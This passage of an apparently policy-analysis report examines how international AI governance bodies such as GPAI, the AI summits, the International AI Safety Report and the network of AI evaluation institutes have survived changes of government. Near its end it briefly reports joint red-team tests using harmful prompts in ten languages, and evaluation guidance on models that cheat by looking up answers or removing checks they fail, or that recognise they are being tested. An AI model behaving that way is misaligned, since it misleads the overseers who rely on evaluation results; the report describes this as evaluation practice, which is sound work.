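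None of the three studies settles what happens to a body like the Trade and Technology Council, because all of them cover only formal organisations with at least three members and a secretariat. Debre and Dijkstra compare organisations with more than 50 staff to those with fewer, whereas most technology cooperation bodies have none or a handful. Even the Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls, with 42 members and 13 staff, counts as small. The data include hardly any bodies small enough to show whether five employees would have helped the council. Vabulas and Snidal's finding that only 13% of informal bodies had died without a replacement also suggests that staff are not essential.

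Debre and Dijkstra also have no variable for elections or new leaders. They report that domestic politics does not explain failure, but their only domestic variables are national income and the level of democracy. Their result suggests that a secretariat protects an organisation against trouble in general. That presumably includes a change of government, but this is an inference.

### The Global Partnership on AI before the merger

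The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) had a secretariat from the start and still ran into difficulty within four years. It grew out of a Canadian proposal for an International Panel on AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science. President Emmanuel Macron of France and Prime Minister Justin Trudeau of Canada made the proposal a joint project. According to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024), every G7 member except the United States supported the panel at the 2019 Biarritz summit.

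The US government joined the following year as a founding member, partly to influence the new body and partly to build a coalition that would isolate China. Trump's officials disliked the name's resemblance to that of the climate panel, so it was changed. They also wanted the OECD to host the secretariat and the new body to be based on the OECD's 2019 AI principles. Trump was president throughout, so the United States first refused to join and then joined without a change of government.

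Canada and France wanted an independent institution under their own leadership. They set up expert centres in Montreal and Paris to run the working groups, so two countries organised nearly all the substantive work. Other members felt little ownership of that work. They also found it hard to contribute funding, because a government can seldom give money to another government's research centre.

Paying for the secretariat was easier in principle, since governments are used to funding the OECD. But to attract members, the founders had indicated that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind. Funding was therefore uncertain, and staff left frequently. A secretariat preserves contacts and files only if the people who know them stay, so GPAI got little of the benefit of a permanent staff. Brookings estimates that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year,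 guaranteed for five years. GPAI's members paid up to €54,000 each for the secretariat in its last years. If all 29 had paid that much, the total would have been about €1.6 million, far too little to employ fifty people.

The members also disagreed about what GPAI was for. Many of the experts who joined expected to recommend policy, but the United States and some large European countries insisted that policy was a job for governments, in places such as the OECD, and that GPAI should build practical tools. The experts grew frustrated and produced little that others could use. Meanwhile the OECD's own expert network produced a definition of AI, a way of classifying AI systems and a project to track incidents.

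Brookings favours the merger that followed, which may have biased its list of failings. But it credits GPAI with one clear success, growing from 15 founding members to 29, including Argentina, Brazil and Senegal.

### The terms of the merger

GPAI's secretariat depended on a memorandum of understanding between Canada, France and the OECD that ran out in December 2023. The members failed to negotiate a new one that year, so they extended the old one by six months. A working group on what to do next, initially 18 members, met five times between January and May 2024 and offered two options. GPAI could keep its structure and move the secretariat out of the OECD, or merge with the OECD's own work on AI and keep its name.

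GPAI's members chose the merger on 7 March. Their senior officials approved the final terms on 26 June and gave ministers until 28 June to object in writing, two days before the hosting arrangement was due to expire. Ministers announced the result in New Delhi on 3 July. *GPAI members come to a consensus about the future vision of GPAI* (India's Press Information Bureau, 2024) calls it a "renewed integrated partnership". The concept note that GPAI's members approved (2024) gives the details.

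| | Before July 2024 | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members | 29 | 44: all OECD countries and six others |
| Basis of the secretariat | Memorandum with an end date | Part of the OECD's AI work, with no separate agreement |
| Money for the secretariat | €54,000 per member | OECD core budget, plus €20,000 from each member outside the OECD |
| Expert work | Own expert group, run from Montreal and Paris | One expert community, coordinated by the secretariat |
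| Expert centres | Paid for by their own governments | The same, now in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo |

The six members outside the OECD were Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Their fees total €120,000 a year, so nearly all the secretariat's money comes from the OECD's budget. This removed the weakness that had brought GPAI close to collapse, because the secretariat's funding no longer depends on a memorandum that can run out or on individual ministers deciding each year whether to keep paying.

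It also made GPAI dependent on the OECD. The partnership's budget is part of the OECD's overall budget, which only OECD members adopt and to which the United States is the largest contributor, although the concept note promises all GPAI members an "equal footing" and decisions by consensus. A US government that wanted to hurt GPAI would now find it awkward to do so without a wider quarrel at the OECD. But if the United States quarrelled with the OECD or left it, GPAI would suffer too, even if US officials had not considered the effect on it.

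The expert centres kept their national funding and gained seats on a steering group, but they lost control of the main programme. Only work approved by the plenary, the regular meeting of all members, can carry the GPAI name. The centres may run other projects under a separate "affiliated" brand, but they must first give members three weeks to comment and must find the money elsewhere.

### What the merged body has done

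The new rules call for a plenary at least twice a year and, normally, an annual meeting of ministers called the Council. The first plenary took place in November 2024. Serbia chaired the first Council, held in Belgrade and online on 4 December. GPAI's record of the Council (2025) lists a US delegate among those present. The delegations agreed on a declaration, although one asked for more time to complete its approval procedures. In the Belgrade Declaration, which GPAI published in December 2024, they committed to meet again in Bratislava.

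Technical work continued in 2025. According to the Government of Serbia, ministers also met in Paris on 9 February, the day before a large AI summit there. The Tokyo centre's workshop in May drew more than 170 people, its organisers reported in *Advancing human-centric AI* (2025). In June members held a three-day plenary in Paris to review the year's work plan, according to the GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's *Report on the Tokyo Center's Participation in the GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2025).

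Slovakia told the Council of the EU that it would host a GPAI summit in Bratislava on 25 and 26 November 2025, with a ministerial Council and a "Bratislava Declaration". A large AI event took place there that week, but it was about education. Slovakia's education ministry organised it with the OECD, according to STVR's *BratislavAI Forum 2025* (2025), and ministers or officials from nearly 40 countries attended, according to the news agency TASR's *Drucker* (2025). There appears to be no public record of a GPAI Council in Bratislava or of a declaration.

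The Council met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, with Singapore and South Korea as co-chairs. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined, bringing the membership to 46. The co-chairs' summary (GPAI, 2026) refers to the Belgrade Declaration of 2024 as the guide for GPAI's work and mentions no later text, which makes it more likely that ministers adopted none in Bratislava. The New Delhi summary was issued in the co-chairs' names and needed only their agreement, whereas all the members had to agree on the Belgrade text. Under the concept note, ministers were to issue a statement or declaration every year, so they are doing less than they planned on this point.

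The staff, by contrast, have been busy with the projects that ministers endorsed in New Delhi, which include a database of national AI policies, data on computing capacity, a study of AI agents and a toolkit to help governments write AI policy. The OECD planned to release the toolkit at its ministerial meeting on 2 June 2026, with support from Costa Rica, Japan and the United Kingdom, according to the event notice *Advancing International Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

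### Survival or absorption?

Gray's method would rate GPAI as active, because it still meets and its list of outputs is longer than before the merger. But much of that list is work the OECD was already doing. The policy database is part of an online observatory that the OECD launched in 2020, and the catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, which the Council wants to expand, also came from the OECD. Counting them as GPAI outputs makes GPAI look more active when nobody has done any extra work. A fair baseline would be the combined output of GPAI and the OECD before July 2024.

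Debre and Dijkstra would call this integration, since an existing organisation absorbed GPAI and took over its operations. Their sample had only nine such cases, too few to estimate what causes integration. They suggest that staff may have little reason to resist, because a larger organisation can offer them better careers.

As an organisation, GPAI was absorbed into the OECD. The OECD would probably continue most of the projects if governments dropped the GPAI name, whereas GPAI would be left with three national research centres and a membership list if the OECD stopped its work on AI.

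GPAI's membership survived, and this may prove to be the more useful part. The OECD's members are mostly rich democracies, and joining takes years. Through GPAI, India, Brazil and Senegal now take part in the OECD's AI work with the same formal rights as Germany or Japan, an arrangement that has attracted Malta and Saudi Arabia as new members. Canada and France did not get the independent institution they had wanted, but far more governments now take part than their own centres could have served.

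### What changes of government had to do with it

As far as the record shows, changes of government had very little to do with GPAI's troubles. Its two founding sponsors, Trudeau and Macron, had governed Canada and France since before it existed and stayed in office throughout those troubles, including the failed 2023 talks on a new memorandum. Both presented the conclusions of the Paris meeting in February 2025, according to Outsourcing Today's *Minister Bogdan Ivan spoke before over 50 ministers*. The United States joined under Trump and stayed under Biden.

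GPAI's money problems and the dispute about its purpose came from the way its founders had set it up. GPAI is therefore a useful check on the other cases, because it nearly collapsed while its sponsors were still in power.

The merged body has kept meeting since January 2025, despite facing the same change of government in Washington as the Trade and Technology Council. Its staff and secure budget probably helped. Its larger membership probably did too, because a plenary of 44 countries can meet without any one of them, whereas the council needed both of its members. Since the merged body had both advantages, this comparison cannot separate their effects. The 2026 summary does not list delegations, so it does not show whether the United States took part or how actively.

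### The Hiroshima AI Process

The G7 has no secretariat, and its presidency passes to another member every year. Under Japan's presidency in 2023, it started the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. A commitment like this can easily lapse when the next host turns to other subjects. The G7 therefore asked the OECD to develop a system for companies to report publicly on how they apply the code.

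According to *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026), the OECD launched the reporting framework in February 2025, and organisations published 25 reports that year. In late May 2026 the OECD launched a simpler version, which covers the code's 11 actions under seven themes such as risk evaluation, information security and incident management. Organisations submitted another 31 reports between June and September.

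The rise from 25 to 31 reports does not show that the leading AI developers are disclosing more, because the new version adds tick-box answers and aims to attract smaller companies. Reporting is still voluntary. The framework is nevertheless clearly alive by Gray's two indicators, and it has survived several changes of government. Of the seven national leaders in the G7 when the code appeared in October 2023, only those of France and Italy were still in office when the new version came out. A different party led the government in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany.

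The division of labour helps to explain this. Once the G7 had given the OECD the task, companies wrote the reports and OECD staff published and analysed them. This work needs nothing further from G7 leaders, so it continues even if a new president or prime minister has never heard of the framework. The Trade and Technology Council's ministers, by contrast, had to meet every few months for its working groups to have a purpose. If Brattberg is right that the council's draft code of conduct was the foundation for the Hiroshima process, part of the council's work is still in use because it passed to an organisation that had staff.

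Japan has also remained a sponsor of the framework under three prime ministers from the same party, and its deputy foreign minister was due to open the June 2026 event alongside the head of the OECD. It is therefore impossible to say how long the staff would have kept the framework going if Japan had lost interest.

GPAI and the Hiroshima framework differ mainly in how they began. GPAI started with several purposes, two expert centres and a fixed-term hosting agreement. The Hiroshima framework started with a single task, given to an organisation that already had staff and an expert network on AI. The same part of the OECD now works on both. Rendtorff-Smith heads the division responsible for the policy toolkit, and the Council in New Delhi listed the Hiroshima reports among GPAI's own projects. If both thrive or both fail over the next few years, the result should therefore be treated as one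 piece of evidence about the OECD rather than two independent pieces of evidence about secretariats.

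## Summits that pass from host to host

OECD staff run the Hiroshima framework regardless of who leads the G7. The AI summits have no staff of their own, and between summits the series consists of one government's promise to host the next one. Governments have still met four times since November 2023, and hosts have come forward for 2027 and 2028.

Switzerland's preparations are the best-documented example of how a government takes on that promise. Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible for communications, attended the Bletchley and Paris summits, and in Paris he said his country was interested in hosting. In June 2025 the Swiss Federal Council, the country's seven-member government, published *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025). The Council expected to pay from existing budgets and sponsorship, and told its ministries to work with India,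 the next host. In January 2026 the Swiss Federal Council (2026) reported that it had secured the money but left the final decision to the summit in New Delhi. There appears to be no published rule on who decides, or on what happens if two countries want the same year. President Guy Parmelin announced in New Delhi on 19 February that Geneva would host, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

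At that point nobody knew what the Geneva summit would be about. "We have not yet decided about the focus," the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider told delegates the next day, though he promised "a Swiss flavour" (Schneider (2026), in *From New Delhi to Geneva*). The Swiss Federal Council announced the theme six months later in *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). In the same announcement, it put Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the particle physics laboratory CERN, in charge of preparations, estimated the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs, and ruled out letting sponsors influence the agenda.

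Brookings estimated that a new international body would need roughly six million francs for a year, so lack of money doesn't explain why the series has no secretariat. Each host is willing to pay for an event in its own country, under its own title, but no government has offered the same sum for an office that would serve everyone.

A week before the Paris summit, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, credited the early results to the summits' unusual format and regular schedule. They also called the series an "improvised sequence of summits" and recommended a more formal structure, with decisions on hosting, a secretariat, participants, the agenda and how often to meet. The hosts' habit of sharing the chair helps a little, because it usually brings in a government that has hosted before or will host next. The UK co-hosted Seoul after its own summit,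 India co-chaired Paris before its own, and the United Arab Emirates will co-chair Geneva before hosting in 2028.

### From "Safety" to "Impact"

| Summit | Title | Who endorsed the main text | Place of safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | The whole subject |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU, without China | One of three aims |
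| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | About 60 countries, including China and India; the US and UK refused | Part of one theme in five |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | 91 countries, including the US, UK and China | One of several themes |
| Geneva, June 2027 | Geneva AI Summit | | Part of one priority in two |
| United Arab Emirates, 2028 | Not announced | | Not announced |

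Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister who called the Bletchley summit, wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. The invitation covered only the most advanced models, and the summit's declaration warned of "catastrophic" harm. PoliticsHome reported that leading AI companies also accepted a government role in testing their models.

South Korea hosted the next summit six months later. President Yoon Suk Yeol wanted his country to become one of the world's top three AI powers, and the agenda grew to "safety, innovation and inclusivity". The summit still produced a good deal of work on safety, including promises from AI companies. Ten governments and the EU signed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), proposing to share information on models' capabilities and risks, monitor incidents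 and build tests together. China had signed at Bletchley but did not join the ministers' statement in Seoul.

Emmanuel Macron treated the Paris summit as a chance to show that France and Europe could compete, and he announced €109 billion of investment in French AI there. Nearly a hundred countries attended, according to techUK, a British industry association. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, describes the summit as being about accelerating AI and adapting to "post-election political realities". The final statement included safety as one of seven qualities, calling for AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy".

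The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the summit text, for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. British ministers complained that the text did too little on national security and global governance. According to the law firm Wiggin, Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the House of Commons technology committee, saw an apparent "watering down" of Britain's earlier position.

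India openly set out to change the summit's focus. Crowell & Moring's *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Governance* (2025), a law firm's briefing for clients, described a planned move from the "Safety" and "Action" of earlier summits to "Impact", especially in developing countries. The Indian technology ministry listed seven objectives, of which the one on secure, transparent and fair AI came closest to Bletchley's concerns. The other six dealt with matters such as access to computing power, local languages, the climate and the influence of the Global South. The summit was also a showcase for Narendra Modi's government, with over 35,000 registrations and a start-up exhibition of more than 500 companies.

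The drift away from safety has not been steady, however. Casovan (2026), in *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, found more emphasis on cooperation and shared tools in New Delhi than expected, and thought it almost a return to the discussions at Bletchley. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (Swiss Federal Office of Communications, 2026) lists the summit's two priorities as prosperity and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". Safe use is still a broader and milder subject than whether a developer can control its most advanced model. Rösti has said that Switzerland will also press for developing countries to take part in AI, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

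*UAE to host 2028 AI Summit* (Middle East AI News, 2026) suggests that the Emirates want to be seen as able to adopt AI quickly and regulate it sensibly. The summits are getting further apart. Seoul came about six and a half months after Bletchley, the next two gaps were nine and twelve months, and Geneva will open sixteen months after New Delhi closed.

### Governments that changed along the way

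The UK elected a Labour government in July 2024, six weeks after it had co-hosted the Seoul summit. South Korea's parliament impeached President Yoon that December, after he declared martial law, and the opposition's Lee Jae-myung won the presidency in June 2025. Neither change disturbed the series, because both countries had already held their summits.

A more serious test came when Donald Trump's second administration took office three weeks before the Paris summit. The same change of government ended the Trade and Technology Council, which had only two members. The Paris summit went ahead without an American signature, and a year later the same administration endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The declaration was not binding, so the administration could endorse it even though Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation in New Delhi, said that his government totally rejected global governance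 of AI.

France came closest to a change of government while preparing its summit. It had four prime ministers between Bletchley and Paris, and Macron's allies were no longer the largest bloc in parliament. But the summit was the president's project, his envoy organised it, and he stayed in office.

So far, no host has lost its sponsor between agreeing to hold a summit and holding it. That is when a summit is most at risk, and rotating hosts does not shorten the total period of risk for the series. If any government has a one in four chance of losing interest in a given year, a permanent host would have a 0.75⁴, or about 32%, chance of staying interested for four years. Four hosts that each had to stay interested for one year would have the same chance of all succeeding.

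Rotation also helps because a new host volunteers shortly before its turn and so starts out keen, whereas a permanent host may be keeping a promise made by an earlier government. If a host drops out, the other participants can look for a replacement, although without a secretariat nobody has the job of finding one. A co-chair that is already preparing would be the obvious candidate.

The choice of hosts has probably mattered too. Modi has governed India since 2014. Switzerland's four largest parties govern together, and the next federal election is due in October 2027, four months after the Geneva summit. Parmelin will no longer be president by then, because the post passes to another minister every year, but the whole government made the promise. The Emirates are a monarchy. These are unusually safe choices, and it is not yet clear that the series could survive an opposition victory in a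 country about to host.

### Would a fixed agenda have done better?

Each new host has been free to redefine the summit, and this freedom seems to be a large part of why countries agree to host. India would have had little reason to spend money and Modi's time on a British agenda about models that a few American companies were building. GPAI gives some idea of what happens without this freedom, since Canada and France controlled its work and the other members contributed little. If each host gives up the original purpose to make the event its own, the series survives by losing that purpose.

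The sequence of events only partly supports this argument. The agenda began to widen in Seoul, while Sunak and Joe Biden were still in office and the UK was co-host, so a change of government cannot have started the process. But the sharpest turn came in Paris, where the host had industrial ambitions and the new American government disliked the word "safety". These two causes coincided, and four summits are too few to separate their effects.

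Britain might not have kept the summits' original purpose even as a permanent host. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes a sharp turn in UK policy. Days after the Paris summit, the Labour government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. A permanent British summit might well have changed its title at the same time. Rotating hosts made the change faster and more visible, but some of it would probably have happened anyway.

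Defenders of the wider agenda can fairly reply that it brought in countries Bletchley had left out. The main summit text had the support of 28 countries in 2023 and 91 in 2026. Many of those governments will never regulate a leading AI developer, but they will buy and use its products, and Bletchley offered them little. New Delhi was also the first summit held in the Global South. Broad themes may also have made it easier for the US government to return after refusing to sign in Paris.

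The two totals measure different things, though. At Bletchley governments signed a specific warning, and in New Delhi they endorsed general principles and voluntary projects. Because the New Delhi text requires nothing of the 91 countries that endorsed it, their agreement is weak evidence of how many would accept safety tests. Support for such tests became clearer in September 2026, when 21 countries issued a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the UN General Assembly. They asked for mandatory testing, shared incident reports and possibly a UN-backed institution, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) noted that the United States and China were not among them. The call is closer to Bletchley's purpose than anything in the New Delhi text,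 but it lacks the two signatures that made Bletchley remarkable.

A second reply is that safety work did not need the summits once technical channels existed. The Seoul statement led to the network of AI safety institutes, and pairs of institutes work together directly. In October 2026 the UK and Canada renewed a partnership first announced in May 2024, with plans for staff exchanges and coordinated tests of advanced models (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). Between those dates both countries had changed prime minister, and the UK had also changed its governing party.

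This reply is convincing for testing and research, but less so for anything that needs political authority. Officials in two institutes can compare test results, but they cannot agree to make a company submit its model. The UK government seems to have concluded that it needs another political venue. Andy Burnham, who replaced Keir Starmer as Labour prime minister in July 2026, has promised to make AI central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. A cross-party group of MPs wants to use that presidency to secure a global convention on AI safety, and called for evidence on how to do it alongside the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Britain, which founded the summits to discuss safety, may therefore make its next attempt at the G20, within a few months of the Geneva summit.

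### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report has kept its original subject under every summit host. At Bletchley, governments agreed that they needed a shared scientific account of what advanced AI can do and how it could go wrong. Britain commissioned the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to produce one (UK government, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025). The report summarises evidence on the capabilities of general-purpose AI, its risks and ways to reduce them, and makes no policy recommendations.

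| Edition | Published | Summit it informed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interim report | May 2024 | Seoul |
| First full report | January 2025 | Paris |
| Two short updates | October and November 2025 | |
| Second full report | February 2026 | New Delhi |

About a hundred experts contribute to each full edition. A panel with members from some thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD advises them, but the experts have full discretion over the content, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). This arrangement probably explains why the report's subject never changed. The French and Indian governments could decide how much attention to give the report at their summits, but neither could rewrite it to suit a new theme.

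The report also has staff, which the summits lack. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists a secretariat of thirteen, eight at the UK AI Security Institute and five at Mila, a research institute in Quebec. The same two institutes supplied the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. However, this is not fully a permanent secretariat, because its staff work for a British government agency and a Canadian institute rather than for the report.

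British support has already survived a change of governing party. Sunak's Conservative government commissioned the report, and in January 2025 the Labour technology secretary, Peter Kyle, sent the first full edition to Parliament. In the accompanying letter, Kyle (2025) presented AI safety as part of Labour's plan for economic growth. Burnham replaced Starmer after the second edition, so a full report for Geneva would be the first under him. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, count the report among the assets Burnham inherits, because it gives Britain influence over how other governments understand AI. They argue that he should keep investing in this kind of expertise alongside his regional priorities, which suggests they do not take that investment for granted.

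The report has also survived the loss of American support. The United States had a representative on the advisory panel for the first full edition but did not back the second. Work continued because no US agency funded or staffed it.

Losing Britain would be a more serious problem for the International AI Safety Report. The UK government commissions the report and houses most of its secretariat, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), and the November 2025 update is Crown property. A British minister could end the arrangement in a spending review without consulting any other country. In early 2025 the UK agreed with the participating countries to provide the secretariat only until they found a "suitable long-term international home", but the same UK institute was still doing the work a year later.

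The UN now has a panel that might offer one. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026, over US objections, and Bengio is a co-chair. The panel's first findings, published on 1 July, cover health, agriculture, human rights and child safety as well as the dangers of advanced models, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

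A merger would protect the work from a British budget cut, but it would also place a report focused on risk inside a much broader one, just as safety became part of a broader agenda at the summits. Keeping the two separate also has a weakness, because both rely on Bengio. A successor would need enough standing to keep governments on the panel and enough independence to ignore them on content, and Britain would probably have to find that person alone.

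### The Nuclear Security Summits

Barack Obama started an earlier series of summits that focused on a single danger and differed in almost every respect. In Prague in April 2009, he promised an effort to secure the world's vulnerable nuclear material within four years. A year later, he brought 47 countries to Washington to discuss how to keep highly enriched uranium and plutonium away from terrorists. Further summits followed in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in spring 2016.

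The subject of the Nuclear Security Summits barely changed in six years. South Korea added radioactive sources and, after the Fukushima accident, the link between security and reactor safety, but nuclear material remained the main focus. As with the AI summits, three different countries hosted, but the founding sponsor of the nuclear summits stayed in office throughout. Obama attended all four, and his officials worked with other leaders' representatives on the texts between summits.

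Countries also brought specific promises, which diplomats called "house gifts". Ukraine pledged in 2010 to give up its highly enriched uranium and shipped the last of it to Russia in March 2012. More than a dozen countries cleared out their stocks during Obama's presidency. A later government could not reverse these removals as easily as it could repudiate a declaration.

Obama's government planned the 2016 Nuclear Security Summit as the last. Participants adopted action plans for five existing bodies, including the UN, Interpol and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has had its own staff since 1957. About forty countries also set up a contact group of officials to follow up on promises made at the summits. Five weeks later, a stricter version of the main treaty on protecting nuclear material came into force. Governments had agreed to it eleven years earlier and had been pressed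 repeatedly at the summits to ratify it.

When Trump took office in January 2017, he therefore had no summit to cancel or neglect. The treaty still applies, and the agency still holds ministerial conferences on nuclear security, but leaders are no longer under pressure to arrive with something to announce. In 2020 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit that scores countries' nuclear security, found that progress had slowed significantly. The end of the summits is a plausible cause but not the only one, since the stocks that were easiest to remove had gone first and Russia had already boycotted the 2016 meeting.

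This does not mean that the AI summits should have stayed in British hands. Sunak lost office eight months after Bletchley, while Obama had almost seven years from his first summit to the end of his second term. Nuclear security also had a goal that could be measured in kilograms of material and an agency ready to take over, and AI had neither in 2023. The AI hosts could still follow Obama's example by deciding which organisation will do the work when leaders stop coming, but so far they have not settled this even for the Safety Report.

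## Technical agencies that keep working together

Governments did decide who would test AI models between summits. According to the UK government's announcement, the statement that ten countries and the EU signed in Seoul in May 2024 was meant to bring together publicly backed institutes like the one Britain already had. Six months later the institutes launched a network. It has since dropped "safety" from its name, but it still lists the same ten members, even after changes of governing party in the United States and South Korea and of prime minister in Britain, Canada and Japan.

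### Why officials can outlast ministers

In 1974 the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye used the term "transgovernmental relations" for direct dealings between parts of different governments that presidents and cabinets do not closely control. Officials who meet repeatedly about the same problem can come to treat each other as colleagues, and may then coordinate their work without asking their leaders each time.

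In November 1979, agencies from Canada, France, the Soviet Union and the United States signed a memorandum to build a satellite system that would pick up distress signals from ships and aircraft. They kept working on it even though all four countries had new leaders by the end of 1982 and relations between Washington and Moscow had collapsed over Afghanistan and Poland. In May 1982 Ronald Reagan let the two countries' general agreement on space cooperation lapse, but the Soviet Union still launched the first rescue satellite a month later. In September the system led rescuers to three people whose plane had crashed in British Columbia. The four governments did not sign a full agreement until 1988.

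AI institutes share some of the conditions that helped this project. Each has its own staff and budget at home, so tests can go ahead during election campaigns. Each also benefits from common methods, because a test score means little unless it can be compared with another. The network has held its recent meetings beside large research conferences, which take place regardless of who is in office. Few voters have a view on how to score a chatbot's answers, so a new government gains little by ending the work.

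Cooperation is harder for the AI institutes, though. No government lost anything when rescuers found a ship, but a test that exposes a dangerous weakness in an AI model can cost its developer money. Many leading developers are American, so the US government has a commercial interest in what foreign officials test and publish.

### From San Francisco to San Diego

The network took over part of the Trade and Technology Council's work. The EU and the United States announced joint work on evaluation tools between the Commission's AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute at the council's April 2024 meeting, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. The Trade and Technology Council never met again, but both sides were in the network when it started. Having an agency to send seems to have mattered more for membership than having signed the UK government's statement in Seoul. Germany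 and Italy signed it but are not members in their own right, while Kenya joined without having signed.

The members first met in San Francisco in November 2024, fifteen days after Donald Trump won the presidential election. The United States became the first chair. Governments and foundations promised more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content, and the members agreed on a joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI. Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes had also run a first joint test on one of Meta's models, mainly to learn how to test together.

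Trump took office in January 2025, two months after the network's launch. The network has almost no record from before then, so researchers cannot compare its activity before and after the change of government. They can still check whether it kept working and who took part.

It held two more joint tests in 2025. Singapore's institute led one, in which participants gave two openly available models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts were attempts to get help with crimes, privacy violations and other harms. Another AI model and human reviewers both marked the answers. The models' safeguards held up better in some languages than in others, and the AI model's marks sometimes differed from the reviewers'. The other exercise tested AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser. Singapore led the part on data leaks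 and fraud, and Britain led the part on cybersecurity.

The reports on both exercises name participants from all ten members except the United States. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, had left in February 2025, and in June the Commerce Department gave the institute a new name and remit.

The US officials kept working with the network, however. In December 2025 they hosted it in San Diego, alongside the research conference NeurIPS. After the meeting it had a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain as its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) highlighted the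 removal of "safety" from the name.

The timing suggests a further reason for dropping "safety" from the network's name. Britain had removed the word from its own institute's name in February 2025, and the US government had done the same in June. By December neither the network's new coordinator nor its host had the word in its title, and keeping it in the network's name would have made attendance harder to defend for American officials, whose vice president had dismissed the subject in Paris.

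*International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) fits this reading, because it shows Trump's officials treating a body from the Biden years as their own. The announcement, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency that houses the centre, says the centre founded the network in November 2024, seven months before the centre took that name. It also gives the current administration's reasons for taking part, which are to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence".

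### The network's first common method

In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement and five open questions. According to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they agreed that safeguards may work differently across languages, as the Singapore exercise had found. They had not settled whether a test should begin with a theory of how a model could cause real harm.

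Several members then wrote papers on the open questions. Singapore covered tests of whole AI systems rather than the models inside them, and France considered what to test first when money is short. Canada argued for openness about methods, except for details that could help someone build a weapon. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), lists the EU's AI Office as another contributor to the series.

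The network met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside another research conference, and released its first guidance. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members, industry leaders and civil society groups attended. It does not list the delegations, so it is unclear whether US officials came.

*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is guidance for outside organisations that test AI models. Much of it deals with the problem of elicitation. A model may fail a question because the instructions were confusing, so testers reword them until it performs as well as it can. But testers who keep adjusting the wording on the same questions will get too high a score, because they have fitted the wording to those questions.

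The guidance therefore recommends dividing the questions into three sets. With 100 questions, a tester might use five to explore how the model behaves and 70 to improve the instructions. The tester would set aside the remaining 25 until the end and report only the score on those. These proportions are a rule of thumb, and a tester with thousands of questions would need a smaller share for tuning. The guidance also recommends marking every model's answers by the same criteria, but allows the instructions to differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do. Two institutes that ignored these rules could test the same model and reach different conclusions about its abilities.

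Some of the advice directly concerns safety. Testers should look for models that cheat, for example by searching for the answers online or removing checks they fail. They should also report any sign that a model has recognised a test, since the model may behave differently in real use.

The guidance covers only automated tests of what models can do. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and studies of how much a model helps people with tasks they could not otherwise manage. It also leaves out most questions specific to AI agents. Members may cover these subjects later and plan to give particular attention to agents next.

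American work is still prominent in the text, which builds mainly on draft guidance from NIST and refers readers to a joint paper by the British institute and the US centre on how to analyse test logs. So the two largest agencies were still writing together in the second year of Trump's term. Australia's industry department published the document, and the Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) says that the country contributed through its own AI Safety Institute. Several other members, including Canada and Singapore, still have "safety" in the names of their institutes.

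### The British institute

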